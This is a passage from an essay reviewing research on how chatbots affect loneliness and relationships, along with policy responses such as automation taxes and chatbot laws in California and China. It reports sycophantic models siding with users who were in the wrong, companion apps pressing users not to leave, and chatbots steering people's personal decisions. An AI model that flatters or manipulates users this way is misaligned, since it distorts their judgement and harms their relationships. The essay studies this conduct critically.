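Most people use general assistants for practical tasks rather than company, so AI might affect their social lives mainly by replacing questions they would have asked one another. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI. About half, chosen at random, stopped for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty AI services.

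Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the comparison group, enough to move someone from the middle to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The group that gave up AI also reported seeing people in person more often, and the time they spent working did not change noticeably. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group.

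Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or thought up ideas with colleagues instead of using AI. But only 7.7% of the written answers mentioned turning to people like this, while 9.2% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, so the effect may come partly from spending less time on a device.

Participants in the experiment knew what they had given up and rated their own loneliness, so some may have reported what they thought the researchers hoped to find. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the result was similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which probably excluded the most attached users. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

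Still, this is the most direct evidence that everyday AI use can reduce contact between people, and the effect does not depend on designing chatbots to prolong conversations. A charity's chatbot would have the same effect if it answered questions equally well. When people stop asking a colleague questions, she also loses some company, although she had no say in the decision.

### Chatbots as company

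Trials of chatbots as companions seem to conflict, partly because they differed in length and in what they compared chatbots with. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. In one dataset, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

Every day during a two-week trial in Canada, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Their loneliness fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to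 a Chatbot*.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on people's relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

These results are compatible if talking to a chatbot eases loneliness for a while without changing how much company a person has. Kirk and colleagues' trial fits this explanation. The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood just after a conversation, but that benefit shrank over the month, and these versions brought no detectable gain in emotional or social health. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that chatbots do not give people the sense of being known by someone like themselves.

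Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran the largest early trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Everyone used the chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

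Random assignment does allow a comparison between versions. In the March 2025 results, people who used either voice were less lonely than those who typed, and people who discussed personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own topics. But the differences were tiny, at most 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The analysis also held daily use constant, although the assigned version affected how long people talked. Those with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and those who typed averaged 4.4. Adjusting for something the assignment affected can introduce the kind of bias that random assignment is meant to prevent.

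The trial's most worrying result was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so this correlation does not show that heavy use caused the harm.

### Do lonely people seek out chatbots?

Such a correlation can arise even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Suppose a town has 100 lonely people and 100 who are not lonely, and that half of the lonely people use a companion app but only a tenth of the others do. The app then has 60 users, of whom 50 are lonely, and 50 of the 140 people who don't use it are also lonely. A survey would find that 83% of users are lonely, compared with 36% of non-users, even though the app had not made anyone lonely.

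Researchers can partly deal with this by following the same people over time. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times in a year. When people used chatbots more for company, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader and more stable measure, the influence seemed to run the other way, because people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, while chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt later. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls it intuitive that lonelier people turn to AI, but finds it more surprising that doing so may make them lonelier.

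Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, or confided in them more, spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues think chatbots reduce well-being by replacing human contact. That is plausible, but they measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so people might equally have turned to chatbots after losing contact with friends. Nearly two thirds of the original users also did not take part in the second survey.

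Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions, although they might be expected to gain most from a chatbot that listens. The companions may not be the cause, since people may confide in a chatbot because they are already having a bad time.

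### Flattery and quarrels

A chatbot can also affect relationships through its advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 AI models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but in 51% of cases, on average, the models said the writer was not at fault.

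Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in such a dispute and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. Those who got flattery were more convinced they were right. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was 28% lower in the first experiment and 10% lower in the second. They also rated the replies as about 9% better and were more willing to use the AI again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery.

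However, part of the 28% may be an effect of criticism rather than flattery. The comparison group read that they were in the wrong, which could have made them more willing to apologise than if they had received no advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot for comparison instead. Among 1,099 people, they found that one conversation with a flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. They measured different outcomes from Cheng and colleagues, but their result suggests that a single flattering conversation may do less damage than the earlier experiments imply.

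Ibrahim and colleagues found a different effect over three weeks. They assigned 1,364 US adults to discuss personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to have no such conversations. People with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent just as much time with other people. They also came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them, which seemed to account for part of the lower satisfaction.

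This is experimental support for Klenk's worry that chatbots may lead people to expect too much of one another. But the effect is small, and the researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People who mostly ask chatbots for recipes will encounter less flattery.

### Handing over personal decisions

Sharma and colleagues used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, to find out how often chatbots affect users' judgement outside experiments. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe something false about the world, let the chatbot make moral judgements for them, or act against their own values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a single transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

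Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which users might come to hold distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Problems were more common when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 of them were affected.

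In some of these conversations, users had Claude write entire romantic exchanges, including instructions on how many hours to wait before replying, and apparently sent the messages unchanged. In others, Claude called a partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The recipients may not have known that they were partly corresponding with a machine.

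Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. Sharma and colleagues note that these users may have really wanted to defer to someone else, without being manipulated into it. Even so, a developer who trained a chatbot only on such ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers also found that a model trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless sometimes gave the more disempowering reply the higher score.

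In conversations that users left feedback on, these patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Different users may have started leaving feedback, or people may have come to trust the chatbot more.

### When a user says goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues looked for a more obvious conflict between companies and users. They had GPT-4o pose as a user on the six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times on each app. They recorded whether the companion's reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Such replies included "You're leaving already?", pleas not to go and hints at a secret.

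| App | Advertising | Premium features | Replies that pressed the user to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

Such replies keep people talking, at least briefly. In an experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. If it simply wished them well, they stayed for another 16 seconds on average. If it said that it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds. Participants stayed out of curiosity or because they were annoyed enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three quarters of the users had repeated that they wanted to leave.

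A company that measured success by minutes of use would count this as an improvement. But in another experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app and criticise it to others. The clingiest and most coercive messages had the strongest effect. A company that cared about revenue over several years might therefore avoid them.

### Is profit to blame?

The table gives limited support to the idea that advertising makes companions more manipulative. The three apps with advertising averaged 43%, and the two that sold premium features without advertising averaged 29%. But Chai, which carried advertising, had a lower rate than either app without it. A comparison of five apps also cannot separate the effect of advertising from the effects of their other differences.

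Flourish, a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Public benefit corporations are still for-profit companies, so the study does not compare commercial apps with non-profit ones. Flourish also had a wellness purpose and no premium features to sell, and any of these differences could explain its result. On some of the other apps, users talk to fictional characters, and a melodramatic goodbye may be part of the role even if no manager asked for it, though the company would still benefit from leaving it in.

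Flattery does not require a profit motive, because a university that trained a chatbot on users' ratings could also produce a flattering one. Profit matters more when a developer has to decide whether to correct the flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with about a third if people had no preference. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. A company that removed the flattery could therefore lose customers to a rival that kept it.

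In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. This supports the account of how approval can distort training, and shows that a commercial developer will sometimes undo the result. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI gave up revenue for its users' sake, because people were publicly mocking the update and keeping it might also have driven them away. Milder flattery is a harder test of whether a developer will put users before revenue, since users may feel understood and have no reason to complain.

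Companies might face less of a conflict if they judged their products over longer periods. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people gradually found the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging and the relationship-seeking ones less so, and the gap narrowed by about 0.36 points per session. If that had continued, the remaining 4 points would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions. But sadness at parting was still rising when the trial ended, and it rose faster for the relationship-seeking versions. Even if people stopped enjoying those versions more, a company could still have a reason to offer them, because they might help keep subscribers.

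## Proposals that change what firms gain or pay

A company that earns more by replacing clerks or keeping lonely subscribers attached has little reason to stop. Governments could give it a reason through taxes, purchases and rules, and researchers could change which products earn developers praise. Most proposals about jobs have not been put into practice, and recent laws mainly concern chatbots.

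| Proposal | What it changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on each automated task | Replacing a worker costs more | Academic papers |
| Equal taxes on labour and software | Software loses its tax advantage | Academic and policy papers |
| Public purchasing, grants and prizes for pro-worker AI | Tools for workers earn more | Policy paper |
| Rights over expertise | Employers must pay to train AI on workers' skill | Policy paper |
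| Worker seats on company boards | Workers take part in investment decisions | Law in Germany |
| Benchmarks that score people and AI together | Developers win praise for helping users | Research papers |
| Limits on companion chatbots for children | Companies gain less from long conversations | Law in California, mostly from July 2027 |
| Ban on chatbots encouraging heavier use by anyone | The same, for adults too | Part of a 2025 California bill, later dropped |
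| Ban on companions that foster dependence | The same, for all ages | In force in China since July 2026 |

### A tax on each automated task

A corrective tax would charge each firm in the layoff trap for the sales its rivals lose because of its layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas set the tax at ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task, where ℓ is the spending the sector loses when one worker loses her job and N is the number of firms.

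In the earlier example, a worker costs $100 a day, AI saves $70 of that, and each layoff costs the ten firms $35 in sales. The firm that dismisses her bears $3.50 of this, so the tax is the other $31.50, or 0.315 of her wage. Once a firm has automated a share a of its tasks, its daily gain in dollars from automating one more is

70 − 31.50 − 3.50 − 100a = 35 − 100a.

The gain reaches zero at the joint optimum of 35%, instead of the 66.5% that the firms would choose without the tax.

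Owners would still dislike the tax unless they got the money back. Each firm's daily profit per original task would be $4.90 lower than before any automation if the government kept the revenue, and $6.13 higher if it returned the revenue to firms in equal lump sums. Returning it would leave nothing for the dismissed workers, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend it on them, through income support or retraining. This would also reduce the tax needed, because workers with more income spend more. If each dismissed worker received the whole tax on her old task, the correct rate in the example would fall to about $21.70, and firms would automate 46% of tasks.

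A tax on profits wouldn't change the firms' choice in this model. If automating a task adds $10 to a firm's profit and the government takes 20%, the firm still gains $8, so it automates the task. Basic income wouldn't change the choice either, because people receive it whether or not they have jobs, so each layoff removes as much spending as before.

Giving workers shares in their firms narrows the gap slightly. Workers spend part of their dividends in the sector, so a firm that reduces its rivals' profits also loses some sales. Even if workers received all the profits, the ten firms would still automate 63.6% of their tasks. No firm would voluntarily share profits to increase its sales, because each dollar it gave its workers would bring back only 5 cents in sales.

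### Objections to the tax

To set the tax correctly, a government would need to know how much income displaced workers recover. The example assumes 30%, but if they recovered 80%, the correct tax would be $9. If the government still charged $31.50, firms would automate 37.5% of tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 60% and the 69% they would choose without a tax. Lost profit grows with the square of the distance from the optimum, so the mistaken tax would lose about six times as much profit as no tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even an imprecise tax would help, but in their model this holds only if the rate is less than twice the correct one.

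Measuring automated tasks would be hard too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax officials could use payroll records, compulsory reports and audits of what firms buy. This evidence would show that the insurance office bought software and employs fewer clerks, but not whether the software took over a task or helped someone do it faster. A new insurer that had never employed clerks would have no dismissals to report, so it could avoid the tax and undercut the older office that paid it.

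Firms might also move the work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge this and suggest international agreements or a charge on imports, like those some governments use to support carbon taxes. An import charge is harder to apply to an insurance decision made by software in another country than to a physical good such as steel.

Reducing automation can also lower productivity. In the example, cutting it from 66.5% to 35% raises production costs by about $6 a day per original task. If the workers would otherwise have been idle, their output and income may justify the extra cost. If they would soon have found equally productive work, the economy produces less than it could have. A permanent tax could also discourage research into automation, which would help workers only if researchers developed tools for workers instead of doing less research.

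### Taxing robots to reduce inequality

Other economists would tax robots even if layoffs cost rival firms nothing. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model workers who chose a routine occupation before robots became cheap and cannot now leave it. A tax on robots protects their wages, and the government cannot compensate them as effectively through income tax. Younger workers know robots are coming and can choose other occupations, so the best tax falls to zero once the older workers have retired.

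In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2023) make a case for taxing robots that doesn't depend on a stranded generation of workers. In their model, robots widen the gap between high and low wages. The government can reduce inequality with income tax, but high rates discourage work, so a small tax on robots can achieve part of the reduction with less economic loss. Using evidence on how industrial robots had affected American wages, they estimated the best tax at between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They also found that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises.

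The tax in the layoff-trap example is far larger, adding $31.50 to AI that costs $30, a rate of 105%. Concern about inequality can therefore justify a modest tax on robots, but the case for a tax that halves automation depends on the lost sales being real and large. Guerreiro and colleagues' argument for a temporary tax also assumes that young people can tell which occupations will be safe. That was easier with factory robots than with AI, which has reached programming and design.

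### Taxing labour and software alike

A government could instead remove any advantage that automation gets from existing taxes. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s, and about 5% after Congress cut business taxes in 2017. In their model, the best rates were about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and moving to them from the system of the 2010s would have raised employment by about 4% and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points.

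The 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they bought it, but this benefit was due to shrink. In 2025, Congress made it permanent and again let firms immediately deduct the cost of domestic research, including software development. A company that spends $100,000 on servers can deduct the full amount from its taxable profit that year instead of spreading the deduction over several years. The estimate of about 5% therefore probably fits current law better than the earlier 10%.

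Firms can deduct wages immediately too, so much of the remaining difference comes from taxes on wages. An employer who pays a clerk $60,000 also owes 7.65% in payroll tax, which brings the total cost to $64,590. Software that does her job for $62,000 saves the firm $2,590, but without the tax it would be more expensive than the clerk. Cutting payroll tax would remove this advantage, but the tax funds pensions and health care for older people, so the government would have to replace the revenue.

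Acemoglu and colleagues want firms to face the same tax on an extra dollar whether they spend it on hiring and training or on equipment and software. Officials would then not have to decide which tools are pro-worker, which critics doubt anyone can do. But a higher tax on equipment would be imprecise, falling on both the machine that replaces a mechanic and the one that trains her to service spacecraft. If the insurance office rented its AI by the month, the tax would reach it only indirectly, through whatever the AI company added to the price to cover the tax on its data centres.

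### Purchasing, grants and prizes

Equal taxation is one of nine policies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose. The others are:

- using public spending on health care and education to support pro-worker AI;
- hiring AI experts in government;
- giving research grants for it;
- rewarding successful products through competitions;
- enforcing competition law against dominant AI companies;
- giving workers a voice in how AI is built and used;
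- protecting workers' rights over their expertise;
- loosening occupational licences.

Their most promising idea is to use the government's power as a customer. The United States spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and government insurance programmes paid 43% of it. Public money also covers 92% of spending on schools. A developer who wants to sell to hospitals or schools therefore has to care what the government will pay for.

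For example, Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, could pay for certain treatments if a nurse practitioner provided them with the help of AI. A clinic would then earn nothing from software that treated patients without a nurse, but could earn money from software that let nurses handle harder cases. Developers would have a reason to build the second kind, even if they didn't share the government's aims.

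Acemoglu and colleagues point to a 2009 law that used payments and penalties to make hospitals adopt electronic records. The share of hospitals with them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. This is good evidence that the government can spread a technology quickly, but not that officials can pick technology that makes workers' skills more valuable. A public insurer also wants to save money, so it may prefer software that needs fewer nurses.

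The nurse practitioner would also be doing work that doctors used to do, so doctors might lose income, as established workers can whenever a tool helps less-trained people do expert work. The same could happen under Acemoglu and colleagues' proposal on licences. Letting nurses and paralegals do more could lower prices and give them better work, but licences are one reason the established professions earn so much. The American Medical Association has opposed wider powers for nurse practitioners for decades.

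Grants would pay for research into AI that works well with people. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024, which Acemoglu and colleagues think is enough to make a difference. They concede that most advanced research now happens in companies, which hired nearly 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. They also propose an AI division to advise other agencies, because the government would need more experts of its own to judge what it was paying for.

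Officials have to guess which project will help workers when they award a grant, but with a prize they can wait for results. Suppose the government offers $50 million for the first tool that lets newly trained electricians diagnose faults as accurately as experienced ones. Several companies can try different designs, and taxpayers pay only for one that works. But officials still have to choose the right result to reward. This tool would win even if it lowered the pay of experienced electricians. Officials could base the prize on wages instead, but it might then take years to award.

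Acemoglu and colleagues also warn that competition causes many firms to fail. China encourages intense rivalry among new firms in the industries it supports, and most of the firms it subsidises fail. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that so many failures at public expense would be politically acceptable in the United States. With a prize, private investors would bear more of the losses.

*The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the US think tank AEI, repeats the objection that officials cannot tell which technologies to support. AEI would rather have the government pay for education and training, keep markets competitive and strengthen the safety net. Acemoglu and colleagues also want competitive markets, and call for closer scrutiny of mergers so that start-ups have less reason to build whatever a dominant company might buy.

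### Voice and ownership for workers

Workers could influence AI without waiting for the government to choose products. Acemoglu and colleagues want unions and other organisations to have a say in how companies develop and use it. They also suggest updating safety rules to limit untested systems and intrusive monitoring. For example, the call-centre company Teleperformance has used AI in Colombia to analyse video from employees' homes. The software records people as idle if they don't touch the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sends managers screenshots of those who eat at their desks.

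A change in German law offers some evidence on what happens when workers have formal power. Some German companies had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. In August 1994, the government dropped this rule for certain newly founded companies but kept it for older ones. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies founded shortly before and after the change.

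Companies with worker directors invested more in capital, outsourced less work and shifted moderately towards skilled employees. They did not pay higher wages or share more of their profits with workers, and capital took a larger share of their income. The study is therefore evidence against both the fear that worker directors discourage investment and the hope that they protect labour's share of income. The shift towards skilled staff is closer to what Acemoglu and colleagues want, but it favours some workers over others.

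Still, the workers held only a third of the seats, so the other directors could outvote them, and the machines these companies bought were not AI. Worker directors might have more effect if they held half the votes or could veto monitoring software. The German result is also about investment and pay, but a call-centre worker may care more about whether a camera records her while she eats.

Rights over their expertise would let workers charge companies for training AI on it. Acemoglu and colleagues object that companies train AI on their employees' work and then use that AI to replace them. Writers and artists face a similar problem when AI companies copy their work from the internet without paying. If the insurance office had to buy its negotiator's permission before training software on her calls, automation would cost more and she would share in the gain. She would also have more reason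 to become good at her job, since her skill would keep its value after the software was trained on it.

She might not get much for it, though. If the office employs twenty negotiators and needs recordings from only five, the negotiators will compete to sell, and the price could fall close to nothing. An employer could also make permission a condition of the job. Such rights would probably be worth more if workers sold them together, as musicians often do through collecting societies. The rights would do little about the layoff trap, because rival firms are not part of the negotiator's bargain with her employer.

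### Scoring people and AI together

Acemoglu doubts that governments alone can change the direction of AI. At an event described in The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), he said that industry researchers would also have to change their priorities. Those priorities depend partly on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare their systems. Most benchmarks measure whether AI can do a task alone, and often whether it can match or outperform a person.

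Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that benchmarks that test AI alone steer developers towards replacing people. They propose also measuring how well people do with the AI's help. Suppose one system answers 90% of medical questions correctly alone and 91% when a doctor uses it. Another answers only 80% alone, but a doctor using it gets 95% right because it explains its reasoning and flags uncertain answers. The first system would score higher on an ordinary benchmark, but the second would score higher on one that tests the doctor and AI together.

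Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others showing that the most accurate AI is not always the best teammate, because people find it hard to predict when a complex system will fail. In an experiment they describe, a language model helped non-experts write better when it commented on their drafts, but harmed experts' work when it wrote for them. They propose scoring three things: the quality and speed of the team's work, how smoothly the person and the AI cooperate, and what happens to the person. The third would include how much the person learns and how much control they feel they have, which the experiments on skill and motivation found AI could reduce.

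Tests with people are slow and expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues would keep the existing tests for quick checks, use AI models that imitate human users during development, and save real participants for systems close to release. They admit that simulated users probably don't reproduce human tiredness, emotions and errors well. Developers could share the cost of a common testing platform. Haupt and Brynjolfsson, who made a similar proposal in 2025, suggest recruiting participants online and running randomised trials.

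Kulveit and colleagues mention LMArena, a website that ranks AI systems by users' votes, as a model for cheap testing. But such a ranking could reward flattery, so tests of what users learn or get right would be safer.

A team benchmark also can't make a hospital keep all its doctors once AI lets them work faster. If AI alone eventually scores as well as any team, the benchmark will show that the doctor adds nothing. Team scores would mainly change what developers take pride in, and would affect profits only if customers such as hospitals used them to decide what to buy.

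### Companion chatbots in California

California has gone further in changing what companies gain from children's conversations. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to ChatGPT. Raine's parents have sued OpenAI, which publicly supported the bill.

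The law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. For users under 18, the default settings must limit each session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. They must also turn off notifications and, with some exceptions for older teenagers, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

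The time limit makes prolonging conversations less profitable. In the earlier example, an hour of chat brought in 6 cents after costs. If a child would otherwise talk for four hours a day, a two-hour limit costs the company 12 cents a day, or about $44 a year. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* reports penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and up to $15,000 for intentional ones. A 1% chance each year of paying the $5,000 maximum would cost the company an average of $50 a year per child, more than it gained by ignoring the limit.

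But the limit applies to each company separately, so a child can spend two hours with one company's chatbot and then open another's. Companies can still show a child advertisements based on age, approximate location or products the child mentions in a session, as long as they don't build a profile of the child. So they still gain from keeping a child talking until the two hours are up.

Adults get much less protection than children. A company must tell them that the chatbot is artificial if they might reasonably think otherwise, and it must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the state's 2025 chatbot law would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable times. The law no longer contains that requirement. An adult who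 says goodbye to a companion may therefore still get a plea to stay, unless the company doesn't check ages and so has to give everyone the protections meant for children.

Newsom also vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. Associated Press' *California Governor Signs Laws Aimed at Protecting Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that the bill would have kept minors from using chatbots unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm.

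Business groups objected to Adam's Law too. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the law's duties too burdensome, and the American Innovators Network said it would cost start-ups disproportionately. The concern about start-ups is reasonable, because the law requires independent audits and a large company can spread the price of an audit over far more users. For the same reason, supporting the law may be less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it seems.

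### Companion chatbots in China

China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to adults as well. They cover services that simulate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction. Companies must remind users after two hours of continuous use and step in when one shows signs of dependence, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Companies may not make replacing social contact or inducing addiction a goal of the service, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) from the Hong Kong agency 香港中通社. They also may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative.

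These rules address what the product is for as well as how long people use it. According to *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), the law professor Chen Liang expects them to move companies away from maximising users' attachment. But companies will find a two-hour reminder easier to apply than a ban on pleasing users too much, because a comforting reply and a flattering one can look alike.

The fines are small. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike*, citing Bloomberg, reports fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 yuan for serious harm to users' life or health. At 6 cents an hour, a service with 100,000 users could earn back a fine of 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) if each user talked for two and a half extra hours. Regulators can also stop a service from registering new users or close it, which is a stronger threat than the fines.

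Companies responded before anyone could measure the effect on loneliness. Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three large Chinese AI services, suspended features that let users create their own companions. For *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions*, Global Times, a newspaper close to the Chinese government, interviewed a 16-year-old who stopped using Doubao for company after the change and a student who now sees reminders of how long she has been chatting. It also reports that some minors have got around the checks. Two interviews can't show whether people are seeing their friends more.

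Neither government's rules would do much about the effect that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks. China exempts work assistants and services that answer questions if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction, and California exempts chatbots that companies provide only for their own staff. So neither set of rules covers an employee who asks such an assistant instead of a colleague.

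## Proposals that change who owns AI and who receives its income

Some proposals change an AI company's duties, its owners or the people who receive its income, whereas taxes and product rules change what the company earns from its decisions but not who owns it. The mildest of these changes is already in place at OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both public benefit corporations. Directors of these for-profit companies must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

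### What a benefit corporation's directors must do

Delaware law applies to both companies. Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024) requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit the company has adopted. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

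Suppose Anthropic could sell the insurance office either a $150,000-a-year program that replaces three clerks or a $120,000-a-year program that helps them. Its directors could choose the second without breaking their duty to shareholders, but they could also choose the first, because policyholders who get cheaper insurance are affected people too. Directors satisfy the duty if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and choose something that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. The law therefore allows directors to give up profit for the clerks' sake but almost never requires it.

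The clerks could not enforce the duty anyway unless they owned shares. Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) allows only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company to sue. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of its stock is enough when that is less than 2%. At the $83 a share that investors paid when Anthropic listed, that is about 24,100 shares, which a small pension fund could own, whereas a 2% stake would have cost about $22 billion. Listing has therefore made the duty much easier to enforce, though the shareholders who sue may want more profit.

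Outsiders may also find it hard to check how directors balance these interests. Under the Delaware Code, a benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years, but it can choose whether to publish the report or seek outside certification.

### OpenAI: from a cap on profits to a foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit business under the non-profit's control and capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money. If one of them put in $10 million and the stake eventually paid $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the other $2 billion.

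OpenAI later proposed to end the non-profit's control of the company, but changed the plan after Delaware's and California's attorneys general intervened. It completed the restructuring in October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the non-profit can stop the release of a model even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

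Delaware's attorney general also represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. A public official can therefore act for people who own no shares, which the ordinary rules for benefit corporations don't provide for. But the strict duty to put the mission first covers only safety and security, so directors can still weigh shareholders' returns when they decide how far a product should replace office workers.

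The restructuring ended the cap and instead gave the foundation shares, about 26% of the company. This is better for the foundation if OpenAI is moderately successful, because under the cap it might have received little until investors had made very large profits. But if AI took over most work and OpenAI earned a large part of the world's income, the cap could have given the public far more than the shares would.

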